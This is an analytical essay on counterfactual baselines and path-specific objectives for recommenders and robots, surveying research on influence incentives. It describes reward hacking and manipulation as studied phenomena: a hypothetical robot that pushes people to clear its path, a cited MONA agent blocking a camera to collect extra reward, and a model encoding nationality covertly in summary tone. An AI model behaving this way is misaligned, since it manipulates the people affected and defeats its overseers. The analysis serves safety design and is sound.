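After a long visit, the user saves a list of favourite topics and becomes agitated. The recommender is allowed to benefit from the list but not from the agitation. The next day, the user clicks only if they have a list and are agitated. To score the new feed, the designer combines the list from a visit under the new feed with the mood from a visit under the default. A user therefore counts as clicking only if they would have stayed long under both feeds. The new feed scores 0 clicks per user in population A and 1/3 in population B. If a third feed earns 0.2 clicks per user whatever their mood, the recommender should choose the third feed in population A and the new feed in population B, but the designer cannot learn from any randomised trial which population this is.

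Showing each user one feed this week and the other next week reveals the missing combination only if everything else about the two visits is the same, including whether the user has a free evening. The trial would therefore rest on an assumption about people that randomisation does not guarantee.

Avin and colleagues note that this obstacle disappears in linear models, but a model in which users' clicks depend on a list and a mood together is not linear. The obstacle also remains a problem in statistics, where *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) treats effects with a recanting witness as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions about how the data arose.

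### Why a random policy leaves the question open

Even a perfect description of another agent's policy may not determine what it would have done on a particular occasion. Suppose a partner stays with probability 0.8 if the scored agent works alone and 0.5 if it proposes a joint plan. The agent proposes the plan and the partner leaves. These two probabilities alone don't determine how likely this partner would have been to stay if the agent had worked alone.

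Three partners can follow the same policy and still differ in how likely it is that, having left a joint plan, they would have stayed under the default. The first partner's patience each day is a number between 0 and 1, and it needs more patience to stay through a joint plan. It leaves the joint plan half the time, and in three fifths of those cases it would have stayed under the default, so the answer is 0.6. The second makes a fresh random choice in each situation. Its departure is no evidence about what it would have done under the default, so the answer is 0.8, its overall probability of staying there. The third has opposite moods in the two situations, so whenever it leaves the joint plan it would have stayed under the default, and the answer is 1.

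With the payoffs used earlier, the joint plan scores 4 multiplied by the probability that the partner stays, and the solo plan scores 3. For a partner who left, the joint plan scores 2.4 on the first account and 3.2 on the second, so it beats the solo plan only on the second. The joint plan's average over all partners is 3.2 in every case. The choice of account therefore matters when a designer scores individual episodes in hindsight or tailors the baseline to an observed partner. It also matters when the same random factor affects the reward through a permitted path.

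Hammond and colleagues point out that infinitely many deterministic functions of noise typically produce the same random policy. They choose the fresh-draw account, in which an agent randomises independently in each situation and under each rule. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes noise monotonicity, which is closer to the patience account. Roughly, this means that raising the noise value can move an outcome in only one direction along a fixed order. Every multi-agent process of the kind the paper studies has a model that meets this condition, so the data can neither contradict nor confirm it.

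Over long periods, observations of what happened can stop affecting the counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) examine the popular Gumbel-max noise model, in which an observed outcome persists unless the imagined change makes some alternative relatively more likely. They show that if the states that could have followed the real action don't overlap with those that could follow the imagined one, the counterfactual is identical to an ordinary forecast. A designer who watches one listener for a month and then simulates a very different month may therefore get a forecast for listeners in general. Kazemi and colleagues restrict the imagined actions so that the observations keep some influence, but this can rule out the actions with the highest reward. The remedy is harder to apply to a baseline, because the default policy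 already determines the imagined actions.

### What a simulator assumes

Farquhar and colleagues compute their objective in simulation. This seems to avoid the problem, because both runs of the model can use the same random numbers and so give a single score. They say this relies on assumptions, such as independence between counterfactual worlds, which a designer can make in a simulated environment.

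But the score depends on how the simulator is written. One programmer might give each user a single random number and compare it with the chance of a long visit under whichever feed they see. Every user who stays long under the new feed then also stays long under the default, and the new feed scores 1/3. Another programmer might draw a separate number for each feed, and the score is then 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9. Both simulators reproduce every experiment on the real users. Statisticians sometimes state assumptions like the second programmer's openly. For instance, *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes a method that computes a nested counterfactual by assuming that certain variables are independent across imagined worlds. That assumption seems doubtful for users, because someone with a free evening is more likely to stay long whichever feed they see.

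A simulator is more reliable when the other agents are programs. If the designer can copy them, restore their memory and control their random numbers, running the copies gives the actual answer for a held-policy baseline. Retraining them for a readjusted baseline again leaves open which equilibrium they will reach. When the other agents are people, the accuracy of the simulator's answer depends on its assumptions about combinations of behaviour that nobody can observe.

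### Learning the response by playing the default

Sometimes a designer can have the scored agent actually follow the default policy and observe how the others respond. Research on online learning shows when this works. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, study a player who repeatedly chooses actions while an opponent sets the losses. The usual performance measure, regret, compares the player's loss with the loss from a fixed alternative, holding the opponent's reactions unchanged. They point out that this amounts to imagining that the player secretly plays one sequence while the opponent reacts to another. A path-specific objective deliberately creates the same mismatch.

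Arora, Dekel and Tewari propose policy regret, which compares the player's loss with what it would have been if the player had followed an alternative course of action from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. If the opponent never forgets, no algorithm can guarantee that its average policy regret shrinks to zero. Their proof uses an opponent who picks one possible first action and, if the player takes it, imposes the maximum loss in every later round. The player can then neither find out what a different first action would have led to nor recover that outcome. The player's ordinary regret is still zero, because every action incurs the same loss from the second round onwards.

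If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the player can learn by repeating each action for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent behaves as if the player had always acted that way. For an algorithm whose ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret over T rounds is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The middle term accounts for the rounds in which the opponent still remembers the previous block. If R(J) grows like the square root of J, the best block length makes policy regret grow like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, policy regret over a million rounds is then about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for ordinary regret.

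A designer could use the same idea to measure a baseline. If other drivers remember a robot's conduct for five days, the designer could run the default for fifty days and use the data from the last forty-five. The real drivers settle on a particular equilibrium, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. The agent may give up reward in the meantime, and the method fails if people hold lasting grudges or their preferences have changed permanently. It measures the response to an announced default only if the designer announces it.

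### Choosing when several answers remain

Hammond and colleagues suggest three ways to answer a question when there are several equilibria: ask whether a claim holds in all of them, report the highest and lowest values, or put a prior probability on the policies. A designer could also plan for the worst case or adopt a rule that selects one equilibrium. The table applies these methods to the program that sends workers to university, where we know only that q is between 0 and 1.

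| Remedy | Hard-working worker | Lazy worker |
|---|---|---|
| Leave home only if university is better for every q | Home | Home |
| Choose the option with the better worst case | Home | Home |
| Minimise the largest possible loss from a wrong choice | University | Home |
| Treat every q as equally likely | University | Home |
| Assume both types skip university by mistake equally often | University | University |
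| Assume lazy workers make that mistake over twice as often | Home | Home |

For the hard-working worker, university adds 3q − 1. The program can lose at most 1 by wrongly choosing university, when q is 0, and at most 2 by wrongly rejecting it, when q is 1, so minimising the largest loss favours university. A uniform prior also favours university, because q then averages 1/2 and university adds 0.5 on average. The two worst-case remedies disagree because the first maximises the lowest payoff, while the second minimises the most the program could lose by choosing wrongly.

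Planning for the worst payoff can make an agent useless. The delivery robot would never leave its depot, because whichever side of the road it chose, there is an equilibrium in which everyone else drives on the other side. A prior based on how drivers have behaved does better there, as does a rule that keeps the current convention. In the job market, the record contains nothing about applicants without degrees, so a prior would only be the designer's guess.

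It is best to start with bounds, because they show whether the uncertainty affects the choice. If the designer knew that the firm hires at least 70% of applicants without degrees, university would be better for both types and the exact figure wouldn't matter. For a held-policy baseline, the designer can narrow the range by sending the firm a few such applicants without telling it about the test. If the firm hired nine out of ten, a 95% confidence interval for q would run from about 0.56 to nearly 1. That would be enough to justify sending hard-working workers to university, but lazy workers need a q above 2/3, so the designer would have to send more applicants or rely on a prior.

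## Whether the incentive returns when other agents learn

If designers keep updating their estimate of how other agents respond, the scored agent's policy may shift the baseline across episodes, as in the corridor, even though the agent can't shift it within an episode. Whether the agent has an incentive to shift it depends on how the other agents learn and on the period over which training compares scores.

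### The gap between an action and a policy

Farquhar and colleagues require that the imputed value not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action. This rule covers one decision at a time, because they take the agent's later actions as given in their proof.

Suppose instead that the agent acts once in each of many episodes, and that the designer observes the other agents before each one. Write a_k for the action in episode k and z̄_k for the imputed value. The observation comes before a_k, so z̄_k can't depend on a_k, but it can depend on every earlier action:

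z̄_k = g(a_1, …, a_{k−1}).

The total score is then

U(a_1, z̄_1) + U(a_2, g(a_1)) + U(a_3, g(a_1, a_2)) + …

Every term satisfies the rule. In the second term, for example, a_2 has no effect on the imputed value. But a_2 also appears inside g in the third term and every later term. An agent that maximises each term separately ignores a_2's effect on those later terms. For an agent or a training process that maximises the sum, there is a path from the policy to the score through the other agents' behaviour, and such a path admits a control incentive.

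The path exists only if the other agents' rules respond to the scored agent's policy. Hammond and colleagues build on Koller and Milch's test for this. One agent's rule is strategically relevant to another's if changing only the first agent's rule can make the second agent's best rule no longer the best. With mechanism nodes added to the diagram, we can test this by using the arrows to check whether the first agent's rule still carries information about the payoffs that the second agent's decision can affect, given what the second agent sees and does.

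Someone choosing where to stand before a robot comes round the corner has reason to care about the robot's rule, because it determines whether they will get hurt. They have no such reason if the robot can't affect their payoff. They also don't need to know the rule if they can see the robot's action before choosing, unless that action is evidence of something hidden, as a degree is for the firm in the job-market game.

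Strategic relevance shows only that a rational agent could have a reason to respond. To respond, the other agent must also find out about the policy, by announcement or experience, and be able to change its own rule.

### A robot that clears its own path

This invented example adapts Farquhar and colleagues' ice cream game so that a robot makes a single choice in each episode. Taking the long path earns 1. Taking the short path earns 10 if it is clear and 0 if a person is standing on it. Pushing the person off earns 0.

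Unlike the person in the original game, this one learns. They gain 3 from an undisturbed episode on the path, lose 10 if the robot pushes them, and get 0 if they stay away. If they expect a push with chance q, standing on the path is worth

3(1 − q) − 10q = 3 − 13q,

so they stay away once q is above 3/13, or about 0.23.

Suppose the person starts avoiding the path after five episodes of pushing. This would happen, for instance, if they remember 16 episodes with an earlier robot that didn't push them and estimate q as the share of all episodes that ended in a push. Their estimate is 4/20, or 0.20, after four pushes and 5/21, or about 0.24, after five. Once they avoid the path, they never find out whether the robot would still push them.

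The table gives the total scores over 20 episodes for two robots, again with the person's position as the delicate state. The polite robot takes the long path every time, while the other pushes for five episodes and then takes whichever path scores higher.

| Source of the imputed position | Short path after the pushing | Polite robot | Pushing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's present position | Clear | 20 | 150 |
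| The person's present rule | Clear | 20 | 150 |
| Records from before deployment | Occupied | 20 | 15 |
| Readjustment to a robot that never pushes | Occupied | 20 | 15 |

With either of the first two baselines, the robot loses five episodes to pushing and then earns 10 in each of the remaining 15. With the other two baselines, it still drives the person away, but the objective continues to score the short path as occupied. The robot therefore takes the long path in the remaining 15 episodes, and pushing lowers its total by 5.

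An own-policy baseline also does not block this route, because it uses the person's response to the policy the robot actually follows. The robot may not have to keep pushing. If its policy is to take the short path when it is clear and push anyone who stands there, the threat keeps the person away.

### Which learners would find this strategy

A robot that maximises each episode's score would not learn to push, because while the person is on the path, pushing scores 0 and taking the long path scores 1, whichever baseline the designer uses. Random exploration is also unlikely to drive the person away. If the robot acts at random in one episode in ten and is equally likely to pick each of its three actions, it pushes in one episode in 30, well below the person's threshold.

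Pushing has an advantage only when something compares total scores over longer runs. Over K episodes, the pushing robot scores 10(K − 5) and the polite one scores K, so pushing leads from the sixth episode. A company that tests several robots for a month and keeps the one with the highest total would select a pusher, even if nobody there wanted one. A single learner could also learn to push if it counts future episodes. If it gives each episode γ times the weight of the one before and plans indefinitely, it prefers to push when γ⁵ is above 1/10, or γ is above about 0.63.

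Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analyse a similar division between a learner and the people who set it up. Two firms each pay 1/2 to make a unit of a product, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity they make. Each firm lets a regret-minimising program choose its output. If both firms tell their programs the true cost, each program settles on an output of 1/6 and earns its firm 1/36.

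One firm can do better by telling its own program that the cost is 3/8. The program then makes 1/4, the rival's program learns to cut back to 1/8, and the firm earns 1/32. If the rival had continued to make 1/6, the firm would have earned only 1/48, less than by declaring its true cost, so the whole gain comes from what the rival's program learned. Neither program is trying to influence the other. If both firms do this, they end up declaring a cost of 2/5 and earning 1/50 each, less than if both had told the truth.

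A path-specific objective that uses the rival's latest output would credit the firm with the 1/32. If it instead used the rival's output of 1/6 from before the false report, it would credit the firm with 1/48, and the firm would do better to tell the truth.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues tested whether a selection process can find a form of influence that individual learners ignore. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner would exploit it given enough training. In their simplest test with rewards, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

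| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by 1/2 now and lowers it by 1 in the next round. The learners' objective includes only the present reward, so they should always defect. Cooperation fails the test because it means that the effect of actions on later rounds has influenced training.

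When the learners trained alone with an ordinary algorithm, they almost never failed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the learners often cooperated, although each one still updated only on its present reward. A larger population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals give selection more chances to spread it.

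The same thing happened in a prediction task with two random numbers, both centred on zero. The best guess for each is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict next time. Under population-based training, learners made worse guesses to make later predictions easier.

Some populations cooperated even when T was 1, meaning that selection depended on a single reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this partly to correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so its present reward tends to be higher. To separate this effect from longer-term optimisation, they ran two further experiments. In one, an outer algorithm maximised the sum of the last T rewards, and cooperation appeared only when T was above 1. In the other, a Q-learner with no outer algorithm was given a special starting condition and mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs.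 Without that condition, it always defected.

Correlation could also distort a process that selects robots over short periods. In the first five episodes, the pushing robot scores 0 and a polite one scores 5, so selection would tend to remove the pusher. If it survives, it scores 50 in the next five episodes while the polite robot again scores 5. The process then copies the pusher's policy without counting the earlier episodes in which it scored 0.

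Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices reward at one step, the benefit goes to the learner that takes its place. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of learners trained without selection. The main exception was a population of 10 with T = 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

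Suppose 20 of the robots rotate among 20 paths and only one pushes. Each person then meets the pusher in one episode out of 20, too rarely to drive them away, and the pusher scores 0 every time. This result holds only while the robots follow different policies. If a company installs one policy on all its robots, everyone meets that policy wherever they stand, and a comparison between whole fleets would again favour pushing.

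Context swapping also failed in a more complicated test, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see visit more often. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders, selected them on accuracy every ten steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and swapping did not noticeably reduce it. The researchers suspect swapping failed because the user populations drift apart, so a strategy that works for one may not work for another.

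This simulation assumes that articles change people's interests, so it can't show how easily real users' interests change. It does show that selection can increase that change without any new instruction to the recommenders.

Farquhar and colleagues later repeated the recommender test with 100 random seeds. Swapping slowed the drift in preferences at first because it slowed learning, but it then made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger. They point out that each recommender returns to the same users after a fixed number of steps, so swapping only weakens the incentive. Their own method did reduce the drift. It included the imputed preferences in the score that population-based training used for selection. If a designer instead trains each recommender on a path-specific objective but selects among them by actual clicks, the incentive remains in the selection process.

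### Learning processes that an agent can influence

Estimating the person's rule from their behaviour is a learning process, and the pushing robot can steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of steering in agents that learn their own reward function while they act on it. The paper's main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1.

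They call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change what the process learns on average. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing a parent. A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter. If the parents always agree, asking either one simply reveals what they both think. Formally, there must be a rule η, fixed in advance, that assigns probabilities to reward functions R in each possible environment μ, such that for every history h of actions and observations

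P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions affect the evidence in h, and so the probability of each environment, but not which goal goes with it.

The incentive can remain even if the average stays the same. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Similarly, a robot that couldn't change how often the person is on the path might still arrange for them to be away on the days when the short path is most valuable.

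A baseline that follows the person's present behaviour is riggable, because five pushes change it from "occupied" to "clear". Armstrong and colleagues show that a riggable process can lead an agent to give up reward under every goal it might end up with. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whatever the goal, the child still asks her, because that leads to a reward of 9 as a banker, while asking the father leads to 1 as a doctor. Yet under either goal, the child would have earned 1 more by asking the father and doing the same thing afterwards. The robot makes a similar sacrifice by wasting five episodes.

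They tested the idea in a small grid world, where the agent loses 0.1 reward per step and can walk to either parent, some money or a stethoscope. The ordinary learner adopts the first answer it hears. The counterfactual learner adopts the answer it would have heard under a default policy of walking straight to the mother.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner, by its own goal | Ordinary learner, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
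|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each says either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either, but they always agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoids them. Until it asks, its goal is an even mixture of the two careers, so it takes the money and credits itself with half of the banker's reward. When the mother would say "banker", it goes to ask her even though it can already predict her answer, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. The comparison favours the counterfactual learner, since the researchers count the mother's answer as correct and the default policy is to ask her. But the second row also shows an agent refusing to learn something it can already predict, which is a fault regardless of who is right about careers.

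### Old records, better models and shorter horizons

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their remedy with an envelope. If an agent's goal is whatever reward someone will write and put in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the reward itself. It can't do this if the goal is what someone wrote an hour ago, or what they would have written if nobody had turned the agent on. The old envelope is like records from before deployment, and the hypothetical one is like the person's response to a default policy.

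Old records are the simplest protection, but they become outdated. If the person moved to another town, the robot would keep taking the long path. Old records of what someone wants can do more harm, as Carroll and colleagues showed with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

Designers could get fresher records by observing people who have never met the robot, such as those on similar paths elsewhere. This would detect a general change, such as fewer people walking in winter, without rewarding the robot for causing a local one. But it works only if the two groups are alike and news of the pushing doesn't spread. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running, so designers would also have to fix the update rules in advance.

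A readjusted baseline can keep up with changes, but the designer needs a model of the person. In the example, the model only has to include that the person likes standing on the path when nobody pushes them. The designer can get even this wrong by inferring it from present behaviour. Someone who avoids the path may appear to dislike it, and the model will then predict that they would avoid it with a polite robot too. The imputed path is then clear, and pushing scores 150 again.

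The same error occurs if the designer starts the simulation with the person's current memories. A person who remembers the pushes stays away, so they never learn that the simulated robot is harmless. The designer has to simulate someone who believes the robot never pushes, using a model based on evidence unaffected by the robot.

When the other agents are programs, a designer may know exactly how they learn. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a method for choosing incentives in simulations while accounting exactly for how the agents learn in response. With people, a wrong assumption about how fast they learn can be enough to cause errors. *MERMAIDE* (2023) trains a policy to intervene on agents whose learning rule may differ from the one in training. It gives the example of simulated consumers who change their habits quickly while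 real ones change slowly.

The remaining option is to shorten the period over which any scores are compared. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons this reduces influence. A system can't learn to influence people in ways that take longer than its horizon, and it may not have time to make up the reward it loses at first by trying. They also prove a converse for a simple class of problems in which the system can change a person once, irreversibly. Given a long enough horizon, a system that maximises reward as the person rates it at each moment will cause the change if the average reward is higher afterwards.

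But a short horizon can also hide the harms of influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today but loses users' trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A horizon of five episodes is safe only if the robot starts with a person it has never pushed, because pushing then brings no benefit until the sixth episode. After a single accidental push, four more would clear the path. A robot that plans five episodes ahead could then score 10 by pushing four more times, compared with 5 for being polite. Only a horizon of one episode removes the incentive to push in every case.

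*MONA* shows how such short horizons can hurt performance. In one of its tests, an agent has to push a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent can earn a second reward by first obstructing the camera's view. Longer horizons made this cheating more likely, but they also tended to improve performance. When the overseer's approval was a noisy guide to the right action, an agent with too short a horizon could fail the task.

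Another *MONA* experiment shows that even a one-step horizon fails if the score for that step already includes someone else's response. A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from the summaries. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Under the *MONA* method, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality. The researchers then replaced the approval score for each summary with the result a frozen decision-maker obtained from it. The model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen decision-maker acted on it.

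A shorter horizon therefore doesn't replace the cut within each episode, and everyone who chooses among the agents has to use the shorter horizon. If engineers train a robot on single episodes but managers decide whether to renew its contract based on a year's deliveries, the year is long enough for the robot to benefit from pushing.

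## Which default behaviour rewards which misconduct

Cutting the path through another agent's behaviour stops the scored agent from gaining by changing that behaviour. But the scored agent still picks the action that scores best given the imputed value, so a poorly chosen default can reward misconduct. Which misconduct it rewards depends on what the other agents would do under the default and on how the designer uses the baseline.

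### Penalising a departure or imputing a value

Much of what researchers know about bad baselines comes from work on side effects, the unintended damage an agent does on the way to its goal. This work also compares the world with what would have happened under some default, but it uses the comparison as a penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

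r(s_t, a_t) − β d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β weights the penalty. The actual state stays in the formula, so the agent gains by steering the world towards the baseline. A path-specific objective instead replaces the actual delicate state with the baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues use conveyor belts to illustrate two ways a penalty can go wrong. In one example, an agent in a sushi restaurant walks to a goal while a dish moves along the belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent incurs a penalty when the customer eats the dish, since nobody can undo that. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call this interference.

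A baseline of doing nothing from the start removes that incentive but creates another, called offsetting. Suppose the agent's task is to lift a vase off a belt before it falls. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent earns 10 points for the rescue and loses 1 for each later step with the vase intact. Over eight steps, it scores 2 if it leaves the vase safe but 9 if it puts the vase back on the belt after one step, so it collects its reward and then lets the vase break.

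Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, test for interference by removing the task reward and checking whether any policy then earns more than the default. If one does, the agent has a reason to depart from the default that is unrelated to its task. They trained an agent with a bonus for keeping future tasks possible, and it interfered by taking the sushi in every episode. When they limited the bonus to tasks that would still have been possible had the agent done nothing, it never took the sushi. With a neural network approximating the bonus, the same change cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

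Neither incentive carries over to the delicate state in a path-specific objective. If the customer's meal is the delicate state, taking the dish does not change the agent's score. If the objective treats the vase as broken throughout and adds 10 for lifting it, the agent scores 10 whether or not it puts the vase back.

A path-specific objective also removes a useful kind of offsetting. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent must open a door to go to the store, and the wind will then knock over a vase inside unless the door is closed. A penalty measured against doing nothing from the start gives the agent a reason to close the door. A path-specific agent whose delicate state is the vase has no such reason, and if closing the door takes time, the agent will leave it open. Similarly, a path-specific recommender that has upset a user by accident gains nothing by calming them down.

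Something like interference can also still occur as a by-product. A music service that scores songs by a listener's recorded taste gains nothing by preventing the listener's taste from changing, but it may still delay a change that friends or concerts would have caused.

Impact penalties and path-specific objectives call for different defaults. Krakovna and colleagues want the default to represent what would happen anyway, even if that is bad, so that the agent isn't penalised for outcomes it did not cause. They leave open how to choose one. Farquhar and colleagues want the default to be a trustworthy policy. Suppose people would panic if the agent did nothing. An impact penalty with inaction as its default would not penalise the agent for that panic. A path-specific objective with the same default would have the agent do whatever earns the most reward among panicking people.

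### Four defaults for one recommender

In the earlier table of clicks, hobby posts got 30 clicks per hundred from calm users and 10 from agitated ones, while outrage posts got 20 and 60. If a share m of users would be agitated under the default, hobby posts score 30 − 20m and outrage posts score 20 + 40m, so outrage posts score higher when m is above 1/6. The table below applies this threshold to four defaults, with invented figures for m.

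| Default | What users do under it | Share agitated | Hobby posts | Outrage posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show nothing | Many go to a rival site full of outrage | 40% | 22 | 36 |
| Show random posts | Browse a mixture of everything | 15% | 27 | 26 |
| Copy a trusted editor | Read a calm selection | 5% | 29 | 22 |
| Keep the previous system | Carry on with a feed that already provokes them | 50% | 20 | 40 |

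**Inaction** still changes what users do, because those who find a blank page will do something else. The table is based on the assumption that they move to a rival, in which case the rival's feed determines the imputed mood and this recommender is rewarded for copying that feed. If users would leave and the imputed state includes their absence, every post scores zero and the objective cannot rank posts.

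Inaction can also mean either that the agent is present but takes no action, as in the experiments with belts, or that it was never switched on. People may wait for a robot that is standing still in a doorway, but walk straight through if there is no robot. If the default is "standing still", the objective is calculated as if people were waiting, so the robot is rewarded for driving through on the assumption that everyone will give way.

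**Random action** is easy to simulate, but it changes what users can gain from their behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users whose rational side decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive side decides how long they stay. The algorithm maximises time spent. Some users get more out of useful items but stay longer on tempting ones, and they can steer the algorithm only by refusing tempting items often enough. If a tempting video holds them for 30 minutes and a useful one for 10, they must open fewer than one in three of the tempting videos they see.

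Suppose users open 30% of the tempting videos recommended to them and all of the useful ones. Tempting videos then average 9 minutes per recommendation and useful ones average 10, so the algorithm shows useful ones. Under a random feed, as under a chronological one, refusing a video doesn't affect later recommendations, so users who get any enjoyment from tempting videos would open them all. A readjusted baseline with a random feed as the default therefore scores tempting videos at 30 minutes and useful ones at 10. It rewards the recommender for exploiting a lack of self-restraint that users would show only under the hypothetical random feed.

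Not everyone restrains themselves to begin with. Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm only if they plan beyond a critical horizon. Those who look less far ahead end up with what the algorithm prefers. A signal of disinterest that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can shorten that horizon considerably. This result is theoretical, but there is evidence that real users try to steer their feeds. Some people in Cen and colleagues' survey browsed in incognito mode or kept several accounts for different moods. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. One wanted to help creators grow. These users would have no reason to do this if the feed were random.

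Random recommendations also give content producers little reason to make an effort. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, study producers who compete for one recommendation per round. A recommendation earns a producer 1, and an effort of p costs p^c. The platform learns from feedback which producer to recommend. Under one standard learning algorithm, effort in round t of any equilibrium is at most

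[η_{t+1} (1 − γ) β (1 − β^{T−t}) / (1 − β)]^{1/(c−1)}.

η is the learning rate, γ is the share of recommendations the platform makes at random, β is the weight a producer gives each round relative to the one before, and T is the number of rounds. As γ approaches 1, the bound falls to zero, so producers who face an almost entirely random feed make almost no effort. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a feed that matches viewers to their preferred category but ignores quality. In its model, creators then have no incentive to work and quality collapses.

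This can make a bad prediction come true. Suppose a recommender chooses between original reporting and recycled clips. Originals get 40 clicks when producers work hard and 5 when they don't, while clips always get 20. If producers' effort is the cut variable and the default is random, a readjusted baseline assumes they make no effort. The recommender then expects 5 clicks from originals and 20 from clips, so it promotes clips. Real producers are no longer rewarded for original work, so they stop doing it.

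**A trusted human's policy** avoids some of these problems, because a good editor rewards good work and doesn't provoke people. But people also respond to the human's reputation. Suppose a program recommends investments. A plain fund earns it 6, and a fund that pays commission earns it 10 if the client accepts. Clients of a trusted human adviser accept 90% of recommendations, so the commission fund scores 9 when client trust is the cut variable. Real clients notice the program's habit and soon accept only 30%, so the fund earns 3. The program keeps recommending it because the loss of trust lies on the path that the designer cut, so this default rewards the program for exploiting trust that somebody else earned.

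**The previous system** is a practical default because the designer can observe how people respond to it, but using it carries forward any harm it did. In the table, half of its users are already agitated, so outrage posts win. Those posts will agitate more users before the current version becomes the default for the next one. If the previous system had agitated only a tenth of its users, hobby posts would have won by 28 to 24, and the next version would have started from a calmer population.

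Even if the designers freeze the old system, producers continue to adapt to it. *CHASE* (2026) simulated this with three language models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked documents by a fixed method, GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly rewrote them to rank higher, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged their quality. In six subject areas, the features that helped a document rank became less closely related to its quality, though the pattern varied by area. Control experiments showed that arbitrary rewriting did not explain the result. The researchers caution that this does not show what happens on existing search engines. It does suggest that designers need to specify more than "the previous system" as a default, because producers may behave differently in its first month and its third year. Hu and colleagues' upper bound on effort also shrinks over time as the learning rate falls. With c = 2, β = 1/2, γ = 0.1, η_t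 = 1/√t and many rounds to go, effort is at most 0.09 in round 99 and 0.009 in round 9,999. Their redesigned algorithms, which punish producers for poor work, can prevent this decline.

Holding producers to their old behaviour can also make a new policy look worse than it is. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a platform that introduced a new thumbnail format in two phases. Each time, a randomised test before launch found no significant effect, but analyses after launch found an improvement. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails once the format was public, or the recommender may have begun to favour content that suited it. The analyses do not separate these explanations, but under either one, a baseline taken from before launch would reward a recommender for keeping the old format.

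A default made by slightly improving the previous system can be misleading, because the improvement may not work as intended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign that reminded users of a short-video platform to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects outlasted the campaign by weeks, because the recommender had learned from users' reactions to it. A designer who chose "the old feed plus bedtime reminders" as a cautious default would probably have assumed less late-night use than under the old feed, when the correct figure was higher.

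### What counts as people's natural course

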